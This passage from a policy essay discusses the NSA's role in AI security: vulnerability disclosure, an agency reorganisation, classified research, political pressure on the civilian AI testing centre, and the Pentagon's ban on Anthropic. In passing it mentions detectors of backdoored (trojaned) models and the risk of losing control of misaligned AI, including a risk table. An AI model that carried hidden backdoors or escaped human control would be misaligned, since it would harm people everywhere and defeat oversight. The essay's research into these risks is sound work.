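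The NSA's best-known mistake was to keep a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked some of the agency's attack tools, and in 2017 other hackers used the flaw in two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, which cost governments and companies billions of dollars. Microsoft had released a patch by then, but many organisations had not installed it. In November 2017, after the leak led to demands for more openness, the government published its charter for using and disclosing such flaws, according to Dark Reading's *white house releases new charter for using disclosing security vulnerabilities* (2017).

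The NSA does disclose valuable flaws. In January 2020 it announced that it had reported a critical one in Windows 10 to Microsoft. *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains* (Loomis and Scott, 2021) explained that attackers could have used the flaw to read encrypted web traffic and disguise malicious software as Microsoft's own, and a spy agency would presumably have found both useful. Even the agency's hackers have wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous, according to *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026). So the NSA doesn't always put spying first, but outsiders can't tell how often it does.

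AI may reduce the value of keeping flaws secret. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody else finds a flaw, the NSA will have it to itself for 20 years on average. If AI raises the chance to 50%, that falls to two years. Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* gives a recent example. In August 2026, a security company used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. By the time a fix was ready in late October, attackers were already trying to exploit the flaw.

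A shorter useful life gives an agency less reason to hoard flaws, but it could also tempt the agency to use each one quickly before reporting it. The number of flaws is also a problem. In April, Anthropic's Mythos found 231 critical or important flaws in SharePoint, one Microsoft product, according to ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*. Microsoft was using the model to repair its own software, so those flaws did not need government review. But if an agency found as many in each of 100 products, the review board would have about 23,000 to review at its next monthly meeting. Daniel and Healey argue that the review process has to change.

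### What the NSA's reorganisation means for defence

General Joshua Rudd, who took over the NSA in March 2026, announced a reorganisation in September that will create five mission centres, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026) reports in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the aim is to get intelligence to battlefields faster. The changes were due to begin in mid-October and finish by mid-January 2027.

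The NSA is giving cybersecurity its own centre, whose director will in effect have the powers of a deputy director of the agency. It has also revived its elite hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, a name it dropped in 2016. The unit will belong to the global intelligence centre and was due to receive a much larger budget from October, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report.

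This separation could help the defenders. The agency's previous big reorganisation, in 2016, tried to combine its offensive and defensive work, and current and former officials told Matishak they considered it a failure. A cybersecurity director of equal rank has a better chance of winning an argument about whether to report a flaw. However, both directors will answer to Rudd, who also commands the military's Cyber Command, and the press accounts mention no similar budget increase for defence.

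The more immediate risk for AI developers is losing their contacts at the agency. Matishak's sources couldn't say what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies and first housed the NSA's AI security centre. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* cites a former official who said Rudd had admitted that the agency didn't know how it would carry out the plan and would "rush into reversible decisions". A developer that reports a suspected spy may wait a long time for an answer if the office handling the report is about to close.

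The defensive work has continued so far. The AI security centre helped publish guidance on AI agents in October, and the NSA issued its warning about encryption in December. Nothing public suggests that the agency's formal duty to defend has changed, but the number of experienced people it has for the work may change.

### What classification does to research

Researchers find mistakes in each other's work by repeating it. The public scores in IARPA's TrojAI programme, for example, showed that some detectors did well on one batch of models and badly on the next. If the scores had been secret, an agency might have bought a detector because it did well in one round.

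Classification also reduces the number of people who can do the research. Many AI researchers are foreign nationals, who can rarely get an American security clearance. Because the results are secret, a developer in London might spend a year inventing a defence that already exists in a classified laboratory in Maryland.

Open work can stop quickly, as it did at the US testing centre. In June 2026 Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Analysts thought publication was unlikely to continue if the security agencies gained more control. In November, three months after the White House finished its testing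 framework, the centre was still not publishing.

Some results should stay secret, such as the questions in a hacking test and detailed accounts of successful attacks. But an intelligence funder doesn't have to classify everything it pays for. IARPA serves the intelligence agencies, yet its TrojAI teams published widely. The testing centre could publish its methods and overall findings while keeping the questions secret.

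### What other countries can't see

Secrecy also makes it harder for other governments to judge a country's AI work. If the United States trained a powerful model at a closed government site, China would have trouble telling whether the model was for medical research or for attacks on its power grid. It might assume the worst and speed up its own programme.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a world in which countries hold back AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This standoff would be stable only if countries could see what their rivals were doing. Security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch each other's progress and interfere. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous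 AI development.

Security at SL5 would upset that balance, because its purpose is to keep out the most capable states. That isn't a strong reason to leave weights unprotected. Barnett and Scher say thinking about this standoff is at an early stage, and they prefer an international agreement. A government could also protect a model's weights while letting foreign inspectors count the chips at a site or measure its electricity use, but an agency used to hiding the existence of its projects would probably resist even those inspections.

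### Political control of the civilian testers

A civilian agency can be just as exposed to politics. In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at CAISSI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former government officials. Critics feared that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry.

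A month earlier, The Information had reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced Cairncross on an acting basis. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reported that she had suspended outside checks of Pentagon contractors' cybersecurity that were due to start on 10 November. If she also inherits his role at CAISSI, the civilian testers will answer partly to a defence department official.

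Officials can influence evaluators without changing a report, because evaluators know who can dismiss them. In April the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, had been in the job for days when the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the request was due to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months. Nobody has produced evidence that the White House altered a test result.

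Supporters say closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre is small and needs both. Private testers have their own conflicts of interest, since AI companies can limit their access or stop using them. Company money also helps pay for some of the UK institute's grants. Still, a bigger budget would do little for public trust if the centre couldn't publish its findings. A legal duty to publish, with limited exceptions for secrets, would protect its independence better than moving its staff to a different office.

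### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in early 2026, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Infobae reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, got around the ban to use Mythos, though parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in June.

The NSA had good reason to want Mythos. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, reported that tests of the model had revealed flaws in secret American systems. If every agency had obeyed a ban, some of those flaws might have gone unfixed until a foreign intelligence service found them.

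A government may reasonably prefer a supplier that sets no limits on military use. But a department that also provides security help can threaten to withdraw it. Suppose a developer relies on the Pentagon for warnings about spies. In a dispute over weapons, officials could stop the warnings, and the developer might give in or become easier to steal from. In the earlier hypothetical example, 95% of the harm from a theft would fall on people with no part in the dispute.

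There is no public evidence that the Pentagon withheld warnings from Anthropic, and the company and the government worked together on the encryption flaws later that year. The ban could still make other developers more careful about what they tell the NSA.

### Money justified by rivalry with China

Intelligence agencies exist to give their own country an advantage, so they tend to judge AI work by how much it adds to that advantage. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told American intelligence agencies to buy AI faster. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said "we simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (ExecutiveBiz, 2026). He was talking about his own agency's use of AI, but a funder with the same priorities would favour projects that preserve its country's lead rather than projects that help everyone.

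The difference matters most for research on misaligned models, because losing control of one could harm people in every country. Suppose American and Chinese developers each have a 5% chance of causing such a disaster, so the chance that at least one does is 9.75%. Suppose also that a new method halves the risk for whoever uses it. If the United States keeps the method secret, the combined chance falls to about 7.4%. If it publishes the method and Chinese developers use it too, the chance falls to about 4.9%, which makes Americans safer as well. A funder concerned mainly with keeping the American lead might still count Chinese use of the method as a loss.

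Some methods would also help a rival build a more capable model, which complicates the choice. Weight security is different because a model that China can't steal is also harder for a terrorist group to steal, which benefits people everywhere.

Barnett and Scher compare the present arrangement, in which private companies lead with little state involvement, with a national project in which the US government races for control of advanced AI. They rate the main dangers as follows:

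| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies lead | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |

Two researchers who want a different policy judge that a national project would keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, but would make war more likely and would not reduce the danger of losing control. Helping companies guard their model weights is a much smaller step than a national project, but moving from one to the other becomes easier once the government owns the secure data centres and has chosen which companies may use them.

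Some argue that a national lead gives the leading country time for safety work. If American developers are eight months ahead, they can spend three months on testing and still be first, but only if they are willing to give up that much of their lead. Officials who have justified the funding by the need to stay ahead will find it hard to approve a delay. Defence funding doesn't always have this effect, though. DARPA's AI Forge includes several problems about keeping control of AI agents, which matter to every country.

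### What only a security agency can do

The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is that only an intelligence agency can do some of the work. The NSA is thought to employ more than 30,000 people, while CAISSI's budget of $10 million would pay for 40 at $250,000 each. The NSA can also intercept foreign communications, and its hackers know from experience which defences are hard to break. A civilian agency would need years, new legal powers and most of the same secrecy to build the same abilities.

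This is convincing for warnings about foreign spies and for attack exercises that use secret methods. It is much weaker for research grants, tests of whether agents follow their instructions, and work on misaligned models, where the NSA has no special knowledge. It also doesn't follow that the agency with the secrets should control the money or decide what to publish. An American civilian funder could take advice from the NSA, as Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research does from GCHQ, while paying for the research and publishing the results itself. A developer would still have to go to the NSA for the intercepted message about a bribed technician.
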